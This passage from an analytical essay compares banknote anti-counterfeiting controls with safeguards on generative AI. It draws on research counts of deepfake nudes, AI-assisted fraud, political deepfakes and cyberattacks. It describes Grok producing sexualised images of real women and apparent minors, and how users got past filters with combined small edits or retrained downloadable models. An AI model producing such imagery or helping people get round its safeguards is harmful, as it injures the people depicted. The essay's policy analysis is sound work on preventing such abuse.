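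Two of NCMEC's other figures are more useful. Between January 2023 and December 2025, its staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-made. The companies that reported them had labelled only about 11,000, so company labels miss most of the AI-made files they report. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 children whom offenders targeted directly with AI-made abuse images, and says that in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. This figure is a minimum because it includes only identified children, but it counts real victims rather than files that companies found in datasets.

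### Fake nudes of pupils and adults

Some of the best evidence of added harm comes from people who discover a fake of themselves. British children can ask Report Remove, a helpline run by IWF and the counselling service Childline, to block a nude or sexual image of them. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counts 397 reports that included a suspected fake in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026. The 2025 figure is about one in five of the 1,894 reports the helpline received that year.

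These numbers are small and depend on what the child believes. The category also covers any form of editing, including methods much older than AI. Analysts judged that 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of those from early 2026 contained illegal images, but they assessed the content, not how it was made. Children have been able to mark an image as fake only since 2025. If the option was added partway through that year, the 2025 figure is too low and the growth is exaggerated.

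Surveys can include people who never contact a hotline. Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About one in 17 said someone had made a fake nude of them, one in eight knew a victim, and 2 per cent admitted making one. There are roughly 34 million Americans in that age group, so one in 17 would mean about 2 million victims. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, reported in early 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had told researchers of sexual deepfakes made from their pictures in the previous year.

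No single cause can explain the gap between the millions of victims in surveys and the few hundred in hotline records. Many teenagers never report fake images of themselves, particularly if a classmate made them. But surveys tend to overstate rare experiences. If 2 per cent of Thorn's respondents had mistakenly said they were victims, they would account for a third of the apparent victims. Only about 24 respondents, or 2 per cent, admitted making a fake. Even if the true rate were a tenth of Thorn's estimate, there would be about 200,000 victims in the United States, far more than any official count suggests.

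Adult victims are harder to count than children. An analyst can usually see that an image shows a child, which is enough to make it illegal, but can't tell from a picture whether an adult consented to it. Hotlines like the IWF's therefore cover only children, and surveys are the main source of data on adults. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries. About 2.2 per cent said they had been victims of fake sexual images, and 1.8 per cent admitted some part in making, sharing or threatening to share them. Because of its date, the survey is closer to a baseline than to a measure of harm from current tools.

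Reports of financial sextortion, in which an offender demands money for not publishing a nude picture, also grew. NCMEC (2026) received more than 50,000 in 2025, up from more than 36,000 in 2024. Most of the growth may not involve AI. NCMEC says offenders usually use a fake social media account to persuade a teenage boy to send a real picture. But it has also seen offenders generate a fake after a child refused to send anything. Refusing had been the child's best protection, but it does not stop an offender who can generate the picture.

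The evidence suggests that fake nudes of people the offender knows add to older harms rather than replace them. Few pupils had the skill to retouch a photograph convincingly, but NCMEC is now tracking cases across the United States in which classmates use "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary picture into a nude. Most of these victims would probably not have been targeted by someone skilled at editing photographs. Inkjet printers similarly spread counterfeiting to people without printing skills, but fake nudes have no equivalent of the cashier or bank that can stop a forged note.

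The argument that attention limits the damage is also much weaker here. Political propaganda needs a large audience, but an image can do most of its damage by reaching thirty classmates. Ordinary photographs of the victim are usually easy to find. The main remaining limits are whether a tool will produce the image and whether the offender is willing to make it and fears punishment. Cheap tools reduce only the need for skill, but lack of skill had probably been the main obstacle for most offenders.

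### Fraud by cloned voice, face or forged document

Fraudsters impersonated relatives, company directors and officials long before software could copy a voice. The losses Americans reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, when capable chatbots were only just becoming public. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses in 2025 at $20.9 billion, from just over a million complaints. It separately counts 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3 per cent of the total.

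| Type of crime, 2025 | AI-related losses | All losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment scams | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
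| Impersonating officials | $7 million | $798 million | 0.9% |
| All internet crime | $893 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

Business email compromise means tricking a company into sending money, typically with a message that appears to come from a manager or supplier. Confidence scams include "distress" calls, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. These calls are the best-known use of voice cloning, but victims reported losing only a little over $5 million to them in 2025.

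The FBI tags a complaint as AI-related whenever it mentions artificial intelligence, so the tag can include scams that did not use AI and miss scams that did. A fake fund that claimed to trade with AI would qualify even if people wrote every message to its victims. Such cases could greatly inflate the AI-related losses, because investment scams make up 71 per cent of them. Victims who never suspected that a voice or chat partner was synthetic would not mention AI. The FBI takes the gap between the $632 million in AI-related investment losses and the $8.6 billion in all investment losses as a sign that many victims do not realise AI was involved. That is plausible, but the same gap would appear if most scammers used no AI.

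The FBI's breakdown of AI-related complaints by type of crime is also incomplete. The 26 types it lists account for only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, which leaves some 40 per cent of the complaints under no type. The FBI did not apply the tag in 2023 or 2024, so there is no earlier AI figure to compare with the one for 2025.

Total losses show no clear break when generative tools arrived. They grew by about 57 per cent a year between 2020 and 2022 and about 27 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, though the average yearly increase in dollars rose slightly, from $3.1 billion to $3.5 billion. Between 2024 and 2025, losses rose by $4.3 billion. Even if the $893 million in complaints that mentioned AI was all new that year and would not have been lost without AI, other complaints would account for about four fifths of the rise. But investment scams that last for months drive the total,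 and voice fraud is a tiny part of it, so a sizeable effect on voice fraud could easily be missed.

Average losses are only weak evidence that AI makes fraud more damaging. AI-related complaints involved an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average, mostly because so many of them concerned investments. Among investment scams, the average was $145,000 for AI-related complaints and $118,000 for all complaints. Among romance and confidence scams, it was about $30,000 for AI-related complaints and $40,000 for all.

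A few very large cases can also dominate the totals. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. That is nearly as much as all the AI-related business email losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. Because that total comes from only 135 complaints, one such case could double or halve it from one year to the next. Companies may also choose not to report losses, to avoid publicity. AARP (2026), an American organisation for older people, considers the FBI's totals probably only a fraction of the true losses, because so much fraud goes unreported.

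Commercial estimates are much higher, and some do not measure AI fraud at all. The consulting firm Deloitte projected in *Generative AI is expected to magnify the risk of deepfakes...* (2024) that generative AI could raise American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. The starting figure is close to the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded for internet crime of every kind in 2023. The projection is therefore for fraud in general, with an assumption about how much AI will speed it up, although people often quote it as a forecast of AI fraud.

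There is even less official evidence on forged documents. The FBI has no category for them. The closest is identity theft, where AI-related complaints accounted for $1.6 million of $186 million in losses. A bank that opens an account for a forged identity usually bears the loss itself and may never file a complaint. Entrust, which sells identity checks, reported in its *2025 Identity Fraud Report* (2024) that digital document forgeries had risen by 244 per cent in a year and overtaken physical ones, reaching 57 per cent of the forged documents it saw. These figures cover only attempts against Entrust's customers that its software caught, so they do not measure losses or successful forgeries. The digital category also includes forgeries made with ordinary image editing. As with banknotes, a growing digital share does not by itself mean more forgeries.

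On present evidence, AI seems to replace existing methods of fraud more than it adds to the total, though the FBI's data are too weak to rule out a large increase. According to the FBI, organised groups in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams and force victims of human trafficking to do the work. These scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. A chatbot can take over the long conversations these workers now conduct, but this changes little for the people being scammed unless the gang uses the saving to contact more people or to persuade a larger share of them. The FBI reports that investment scammers do use AI to generate thousands of tailored conversations quickly, which suggests that some gangs are expanding. The phishing experiments also point towards an increase in fraud, because the largest gain was in the number of messages one offender can send.

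Payment is the main remaining bottleneck. A victim has to agree to send a large sum, and the gang has to move it out of reach before anyone stops the transfer. The FBI estimates that Operation Level Up, its effort against cryptocurrency investment scams, has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. This kind of defence works equally well whether a person or a machine wrote the messages, but it has to handle each case separately, so it would struggle to keep up if cheaper messages produced many more victims.

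### Political deception

The best evidence on how much AI added to political deception in 2024 is Kapoor and Narayanan's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), which examined every case in a database that *Wired* had compiled from elections around the world. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, had used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation.

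For each of the other 39 cases, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, by hiring a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor. It was never more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database used a paid actor and no AI. They also cited a count of misinformation about the 2024 American election by the News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, in which crude manipulations made without AI outnumbered AI-made ones by about seven to one.

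Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimate is a direct test of marginal risk, and a more careful one than most. But journalists had compiled the cases, so the database left out small local fakes and those that nobody noticed. The estimate also matters more for large numbers of fakes. At a few hundred dollars each without AI, a thousand different false videos, one for every district, would cost several hundred thousand dollars. With AI, they would cost very little. The finding therefore rules out a large gain from AI for the fakes that people made in 2024, but not for a strategy that depends on volume.

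Campaigns used far more AI in the American midterm elections of November 2026 than in 2024. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (Nieman Lab, November 2026) cites a count by Poynter, a journalism institute, and puts the sum at over 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The multiple is so large partly because the 2024 figure was small, at most about $62,000 by implication. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party paid for about 90 per cent of the ads. The $187 million was less than 2 per cent of the roughly $10.8 billion in total spending that AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, had forecast for the 2025–26 election cycle.

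Deception did not grow in proportion to AI output. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (Fortune, October 2026) describes uses ranging from stand-ins for stock footage to deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. A generated shot of a factory misleads nobody about anything that matters, and an actor or a library clip would have served the same purpose, but a fabricated speech may lead viewers to believe the candidate said the words. The $187 million includes both kinds of use and does not show how much went to each.

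By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks campaign advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 per cent of them did not disclose it. Undisclosed videos are not necessarily deceptive. If half of the 220 were deceptive, as in the 2024 sample, there would have been about 110 in one country, compared with 39 worldwide in 2024. This comparison is very rough because researchers found the cases in the two collections differently.

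Most of this spending probably replaced other ads, since campaigns with $187 million to spend on advertising would almost certainly have spent it anyway, often on ads that were misleading in the old ways. The fabricated speech is the most likely addition. Campaigns could always afford to hire an impersonator, but the result was rarely convincing, and few campaigns seem to have tried it.

Simon and Altay emphasise the difficulty of getting people's attention, but campaigns can buy an audience, whereas an anonymous account with a convincing fake still has to find one. Cheap production therefore helps well-funded groups more than people without money or followers. Campaigns still have to persuade voters, who know that political ads are meant to influence them, and the field experiments that Simon and Altay cite found little effect. None of the counts from 2026 measures whether the fakes changed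 anyone's mind, or the harm to a politician who has to spend the last weeks of a campaign denying words that a machine produced.

### Cyberattacks by familiar methods

Attacks on computer systems followed a similar pattern in autumn 2026. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency said the attacks were not novel, only faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it had seen. Where that practice was missing, more attempts could still mean more damage. The remaining constraint is how quickly organisations repair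 known weaknesses, and an attacker who can try many targets at little cost is more likely to find one that has not done so. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, which is at least an eightfold rise in the monthly rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has established how many, and better reporting could explain some of the rise. The jump suggests that AI is adding attacks rather than just replacing those people would have carried out by hand, because replacement alone would not raise the total within a few months.

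## Safeguards built into generative tools, compared with the banknote controls

The companies behind generative tools already use controls that resemble those in copiers and printers. The table pairs each with its closest banknote counterpart.

| Safeguard in generative tools | Closest banknote control | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | Copier or program that will not copy a note | The tool has to judge the request, because no mark shows that it is forbidden |
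| Leaving material out of the training data | Copier that will not copy a note | The model lacks the ability, but users of downloadable models can restore it |
| Invisible watermark in the output | Yellow dots from colour laser printers | The watermark usually identifies the tool, not the user |
| Signed record of a file's origin | Holograms and other features of genuine notes | Most genuine files have no record |

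### Refusing requests

A developer can remove sexual images, or pictures of children, from the training data, so that the model never learns to combine the two well. Searches of training data produced most of the AI-tagged reports NCMEC received in 2025. The developer can also train the model to decline certain requests, and run a separate program, called a classifier, that checks each request and each finished image.

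A copier detects rings that a central bank printed on the note. A photograph of a classmate has no such mark, so an image tool has to determine whether the picture shows a real person, whether the change is sexual and whether the person agreed to it.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) shows how hard it is to detect sexualised pictures of real people automatically. It studied Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, which users can ask in a public post to alter a picture. An AI model flagged 2,643 of 50,041 image conversations as cases where a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had supplied it. A researcher checked every flagged case and confirmed 1,526. The other 1,117 were false alarms, or about 2.3 per cent of all the innocent conversations. By comparison, Murdoch could not produce a single false alarm from Photoshop's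 banknote detector.

The researchers had set their model to catch as much abuse as possible because a person would review its choices. A company that used it to block requests automatically would refuse about three innocent requests for every four abusive ones. People also disagree about such cases. When three of the researchers labelled the same 200 conversations, their agreement score was about 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

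Users rarely needed to ask for a nude. About 60 per cent of the confirmed conversations involved making clothes more revealing, and 42 per cent involved removing clothes or showing more skin. Users also asked to change a pose, make fabric transparent or enlarge a body part, and three quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of change. A filter that looks only for nudity, or that judges each small edit separately, would miss many of these requests.

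Consent is even harder to verify, because a picture doesn't show whether the person agreed. In 57 of the 1,526 cases the user claimed to be the person shown, and Fontana and colleagues could not check even those claims. A tool could avoid the problem with a cruder rule, refusing to sexualise any photograph of a real person. This would block some lawful uses, as Photoshop does when it refuses to open a legal scan of a banknote, but the loss to honest customers seems small.

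### Marking fakes and marking genuine files

SynthID, which Google introduced in 2023, is the best-known invisible watermark. For pictures, one neural network slightly changes pixels across the whole image, and another looks for the resulting pattern. For text, the system slightly shifts the model's odds of choosing each suitable word, which leaves a pattern that a detector can find in a long passage but much less reliably in a short one. The signal is spread widely, like the yellow dots repeated across a page, which helps it survive ordinary cropping and compression.

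The dots give police a printer's serial number, whereas a watermark of this kind usually shows only which company's tool made the file. The company can name the user only if its records link the file to an account. Police also had one program that decoded the dots from every participating manufacturer, but a detector for one AI company's watermark generally cannot read another's. If anyone can use a detector, offenders can check whether a fake still carries the mark, but if access is restricted, ordinary viewers cannot check. Central banks faced the same choice and mostly chose secrecy.

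Labels also have to reach the people who need them, but companies had labelled only about 7 per cent of the files that NCMEC's staff identified as AI-made. Many of the tools probably added no watermark, so this figure doesn't measure how well watermark detectors work. It does measure how rarely marking, detection and labelling together led to a label on one of the most serious kinds of content.

Signed records, by contrast, are used to authenticate genuine files. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program records who made the file and with what tool, computes a digital fingerprint of the content, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has altered the picture since it was signed. Some AI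 generators also attach records that identify the image as machine-made.

Every genuine banknote of a given design has the same features, so a shop that refuses notes without them turns away almost no honest customers. Most genuine photographs have no signed record, because the camera never made one or a website removed it during upload. In an invented example, a newsroom receives 1,000 pictures, of which 10 are fake, and 5 per cent of the genuine ones carry a record. Rejecting everything unsigned would stop the 10 fakes and about 940 genuine pictures. Until records are common, a missing one is almost no evidence that a picture is fake, though a valid one is still useful evidence. A record also cannot show that a genuine photograph has a false caption.

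### When everyone knows the image is fake

A counterfeit note does harm only if someone takes it for a real one. The pictures that Grok made on X were labelled about as clearly as possible, because the chatbot posted them from its own account, beneath the user's request. Hardly anyone who saw the exchange could have mistaken the result for a photograph. Yet a woman who found a picture of herself replied, "Immediately delete this" (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

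She was objecting to what others could see and to having no say in it. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, a category that also includes real pictures shared without consent. The interviewees described distress, isolation and broken relationships. A watermark would not have prevented this, though it could help a platform find copies of an image and help police trace the tool that made it. To protect the subject, a safeguard has to stop the image from being made or remove it quickly.

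Verification is more useful against fraud, provided it happens before payment. The best check often works however good the fake is. For example, an employee who receives a video call from a supposed director can hang up and ring the director on a known number.

### Which of the banknote conditions still hold

Banknote controls depended on a few cooperative manufacturers, a small set of objects to protect, equipment that owners could not easily alter, and people with a chance to inspect each note. Large AI services meet the first condition fairly well, since a handful of companies run the most widely used tools. But these companies compete, and one that refuses more requests may lose customers. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that in July companies discussed with the European Commission's AI Office "marginal-risk" clauses that would let a developer relax its own safeguards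 if a rival released an unsafe model. The AI Office said that companies could use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with evidence. Copier makers had less reason to fear losing customers to a less strict rival, because they all belonged to one trade association.

Generative tools also have many small suppliers. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) found links to 54 commercial "nudify" apps in six Reddit communities between June and November 2025. Some apps paid users in credits for recruiting others, and two thirds of the posts that mentioned an app included a referral link. These companies sell the output that safeguards are meant to block, whereas copier companies did not advertise their machines to counterfeiters.

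Downloadable models differ most from the banknote case, because users can retrain them and no company can block what the users produce. On the anonymous forum 4chan, Medeiros and colleagues found guides linking to 156 add-on files, each for making an image model depict a particular person. The files covered 141 female celebrities and no men. Canadian counterfeiters traded banknote images in much the same way.

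Some skill is still necessary. Forum members asked others to make an image for them 17,702 times, and the researchers' software identified only 62 of those requests as fulfilled. The software misses some replies, but most people who could not make the images evidently struggled to get them this way. Of the 71 named users who began posting fakes after first taking part in some other way, 40 had previously exchanged posts with someone who taught the methods. Even on this technical forum, Grok, a commercial service, accounted for 13 per cent of mentions of particular models, slightly more than Stable Diffusion, a family of downloadable models. Refusals by commercial services therefore matter even to people who know how to avoid them.

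The hardest problem to remedy is that there is no single object to protect. A central bank can put the same mark on every note in a series, but nobody can mark every face. A platform could store fingerprints of images that victims have reported, as Stop NCII does, but this works only after somebody has made the image and the victim has found out about it.

Opportunities to detect a fake vary. A shop assistant can tilt a note before accepting it, and a bank's machines will examine it later. Platforms could similarly scan uploads for watermarks. Nobody makes such checks on phone calls, and a parent who hears a child's cloned voice asking for help has little time to think.

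### Grok in January 2026

In December 2025 X gave its users an image editor, which was free, with a daily limit, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 31 December Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger and colleagues counted 311,762 images from Grok in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from then on, a fourteenfold rise. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of the later images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women.

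The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days. Its total is higher partly because it also counted men and children, and it included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Its sample of 20,000 contained 101 sexualised images of children, which it scaled up to 23,338, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, gives the figure as "at least" 23,000 and calls the images child sexual abuse material. The count doesn't establish a firm minimum or show that every image meets that legal description.

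Most of the Grok images must have been additions, because there were far too many of them to have replaced fakes from older tools. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. Videos take more work to make than still pictures, but the gap is very large.

The tool was already free before 31 December, however. On that day the platform's owner showed people what it could do and treated it as a joke. Publicity and apparent permission therefore deserve part of the blame, along with ease of use. Fontana and colleagues add another reason. Someone who wanted to humiliate a person with a fake used to have to find a tool, upload a picture, generate the image in private and then publish it somewhere else. On X a single public reply did all of this, which removed the work of distribution as well as the need for skill.

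X then limited Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 January. On 14 January it announced measures to stop Grok undressing real people, according to Mahima Kapoor (2026) in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. The table shows what researchers measured on X.

| Period | Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December to 1 January | AI Forensics | Share of images showing people in minimal clothing | About half |
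| 13 to 14 January | AI Forensics | The same | Under 10% |
| 19 February to 27 March | Fontana and colleagues | Share of image conversations where Grok met a request to sexualise a real person | About 3% |

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) provides the best evidence that the restrictions worked on X, because the group used the same measure both times. The share fell by more than four fifths, and Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell too. Most of that change came before X announced its second step, so the paywall or unannounced changes to the software probably caused it. Public interest may also have faded on its own, and the data cannot separate these causes.

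Fontana and colleagues used a narrower definition, so the last row is not evidence of a further fall. The abuse persisted for five weeks after the new rules, making up a few per cent of image conversations on most days and just over 6 per cent on one. They could not retrieve the pictures in another 1,436 conversations, some of which X may have deleted. Even if all of these had been abusive, the overall share would have stayed below 6 per cent.

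Of the 839 users behind the confirmed cases, 170 repeat offenders accounted for 56 per cent of the cases, and the nine busiest for 20 per cent. Suspending those nine accounts would have been far easier than building a perfect filter. In Canada, a few people had similarly been responsible for much of the counterfeiting, which helped the police.

It is unclear how much of the fall on X came from activity moving elsewhere. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics found that users could still generate far more explicit pictures, including full nudity. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding images of people who appeared to be minors. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes explicit fakes on Grok's platform in June. Users of the app generate pictures in private, so outsiders cannot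 count them the way they can count public posts. The copier controls had left a similar gap for inkjet printers. Even so, a picture that stays on one phone does less harm than one that the victim's friends and colleagues can see under her own post.

### Closed sites and model-sharing rules

Reddit banned its main deepfake community in February 2018. Many of its members moved to MrDeepfakes, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). MrDeepfakes closed on 5 May 2025 after a company it relied on withdrew its services. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or synthetic, without consent.

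Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, measured what happened next on 4chan and two other forums they do not name. For each section devoted to fakes, they weighted other pornographic sections of the same site so that their average matched its path before the events. They used that average to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

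| Section | Extra posts a week | Extra new contributors a week | Stands out from chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 | 111 | Yes |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 | 11 | Yes |
| Website B, fakes | 17 | Not measured | No |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | Not measured | No |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | Not measured | Weakly |

The 4chan result is weak because there were only ten boards to compare and an attack had taken the site offline for much of April. But in 86 per cent of a sample of 1,000 opening posts there, users asked for a fake, mostly of private individuals such as classmates, colleagues and partners.

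Activity on the sites clearly did not fall, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure and the law caused it to rise, as people moved from one site to others. Migration can explain only part of the increase. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts, an average of fewer than 200 a week, while the extra posts on Website A alone came to 737. Image generators were also improving and spreading in 2025. That would have raised the number of fakes but not the number of ordinary pornographic posts in the comparison group, so the growth would look like an effect of the closure and the law. Website A had begun to pull ahead in March, before either event. The researchers suggest this may reflect users anticipating the new rules or the start of enforcement under Britain's Online Safety Act.

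Restrictions on sharing models also seem to have moved some of the sharing elsewhere. Civitai, a large site where users share image models, removed models of real people in May 2025. Medeiros and colleagues saw a brief rise in posts about such tools on 4chan in July and August, and one user complained of having to make private versions since the ban. However, their data start on 9 June, so they have no count from before the ban and only a partial one for June. The rise also does not show how much sharing stopped.

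Another change had a clearer effect. In October 2025 the nudify app that Reddit users promoted most reserved the right to cancel its rewards, and promotion of it dwindled. Most later mentions were complaints about lost credits. The researchers counted advertisements, not images, and some users moved to rival apps, but fewer advertisements should mean fewer new users.

In each of these cases, determined users found another route. A closure probably does more to discourage people who would not bother to look for one, but these forum counts are a poor way to detect that effect because they follow people who are still posting. Evaluations of the Counterfeit Deterrence System have the same weakness.

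### What the law required by December 2026

The European Union's AI Act now requires marks as well as refusals. Since 2 August 2026, it has required chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI, deepfakes to carry labels, and generated content to carry marks that software can read (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). An amending law, which took effect on 27 July (ComplexDiscovery, *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*, 2026), delayed the marking duty for tools already on the market. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) reports that this grace period ended on 2 December. The European Parliament had proposed ending it on 2 November, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* announcement.

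The duty covers text, audio, images and video. Marks must be effective, interoperable and robust only "as far as this is technically feasible", and tools that merely assist with standard editing are exempt. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Anthropic has set out how it will mark its models' text, and Uuk reports that experts reject the claim that marking makes AI writing worse. The duty does not bind a private user who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model.

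The same amending law banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. It covers tools built for the purpose, and general tools where such output is reasonably foreseeable and the maker has not taken adequate steps to prevent it. Unlike the agreement with copier makers, the ban is compulsory and holds suppliers responsible for missing safeguards.

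The ban does not cover all the abuse on X. It concerns a person's "intimate parts" or sexually explicit activity, and Jarovsky notes an exemption for edits that do not increase the exposure of intimate parts. A picture that puts a woman in a bunny suit may therefore remain lawful under this rule, even if she finds it degrading.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its services. X's three annual reports never mentioned Grok, and X classed the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. The European Commission opened a case early in 2026 and had not decided it by 3 December. Vergnolle argues that if regulators cannot act on images that are so clearly illegal, they will struggle with disinformation.

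In the United States, the Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025 and immediately made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms had a year to set up a process for removing reported images, and since 19 May 2026 they must remove them within 48 hours of a report. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. Medeiros and colleagues note that the Act does not cover people who ask for fakes, teach others to make them or supply the tools.

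Removal worked badly before the new duty. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier test in which complaints to X about intimate images led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints led to fast ones. During the Grok episode, 29 per cent of the sampled sexualised images of children were still on X on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The new duty is meant to shorten such delays. The counts in the forum study by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro end in September 2025, nearly eight months before the duty began, so they can't be used to test it. Britain is taking a similar approach. In September 2026 its online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), warned companies that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against the spread of such images.

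California's AI Transparency Act focuses on marking generated media. Makers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users must embed a hidden disclosure in the output, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. California passed the Act in 2024 and in 2025 postponed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The 2025 amendment also requires large platforms, from 2027, to show users any record of origin that a file carries, and makers of cameras and phones, from 2028, to offer one. If those provisions work, they will address the main weakness of signed records, which is that few genuine pictures have them and few viewers see them.

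### Dennett's proposal to punish "counterfeit people"

In May 2023 the American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed controls on AI modelled on the law against counterfeit money. He argued in *The Atlantic* that societies have always punished counterfeiting severely because it undermines trust. He said AI now let anyone make "counterfeit people", systems that pass for human beings online, and he thought these more dangerous than false money. People instinctively treat anything that talks sensibly as a person, he wrote, so whoever controls such systems could manipulate voters until democracy failed. He wanted watermarks on the output, severe penalties for disabling them, and company liability for "any misuse of the products (and of the products of their products)", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*.

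In *Counterfeit digital persons*, Schliesser (2023) disputes Dennett's account of why the old penalties for counterfeiting were so harsh. Schliesser argues that counterfeit money mainly harmed the ruler, who needed control of the currency to pay salaries and collect taxes, and that forged coins sometimes helped trade when metal was scarce. Countries later dropped the death penalty for counterfeiting as power passed from monarchs to parliaments. The objection is fair, but it fits modern banknotes less well because the loss now falls on whoever is left holding a fake.

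Tim Worstall, replying to Schliesser's essay, distinguished coins made of cheap metal, which cheated whoever accepted them, from good coins made at the wrong mint, which cheated only the king. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* develops the distinction and suggests that some hostility to AI comes from educated people who fear losing their advantage, much as kings feared losing theirs. That may explain some critics' motives but, as the post concedes, it does not answer Dennett's worry about manipulation. A cloned voice used to ask for money resembles the cheap-metal coin. Grok's pictures resemble neither coin because they cheated nobody who looked at them, so a law modelled on counterfeiting would not cover the largest episode of abuse so far.

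The offence is also hard to define. Splice Today's *I Am the Most Dangerous Artifact in Human History* complains that Dennett never made clear what he wanted to punish, and asks whether he meant ChatGPT. A banknote is counterfeit if the issuer did not make it, but there is no comparable test for a counterfeit person. A chatbot that says it is AI deceives nobody, and the EU's disclosure rule now treats failing to say so as the violation.

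The banknote record supports Dennett's demand for company liability more than his call for harsh sentences, since a few manufacturers could build controls into millions of machines. Harsh sentences do little to deter casual offenders who do not expect to be caught, as economic models of counterfeiting imply. Liability would put the most pressure on the large services, which have money to lose, and would be hard to enforce against an anonymous person who shares an altered model.

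Schliesser mainly worries that fear of deception may lead governments to overreact, and that the resulting surveillance would itself damage trust. The yellow dots give this some support, because a code justified by counterfeiting was later used to investigate other documents. A rule that every AI file must identify its user would carry the same risk on a much larger scale. The marking laws in Europe and California avoid this for now, because the marks they require show that a machine made the file, not who asked for it.
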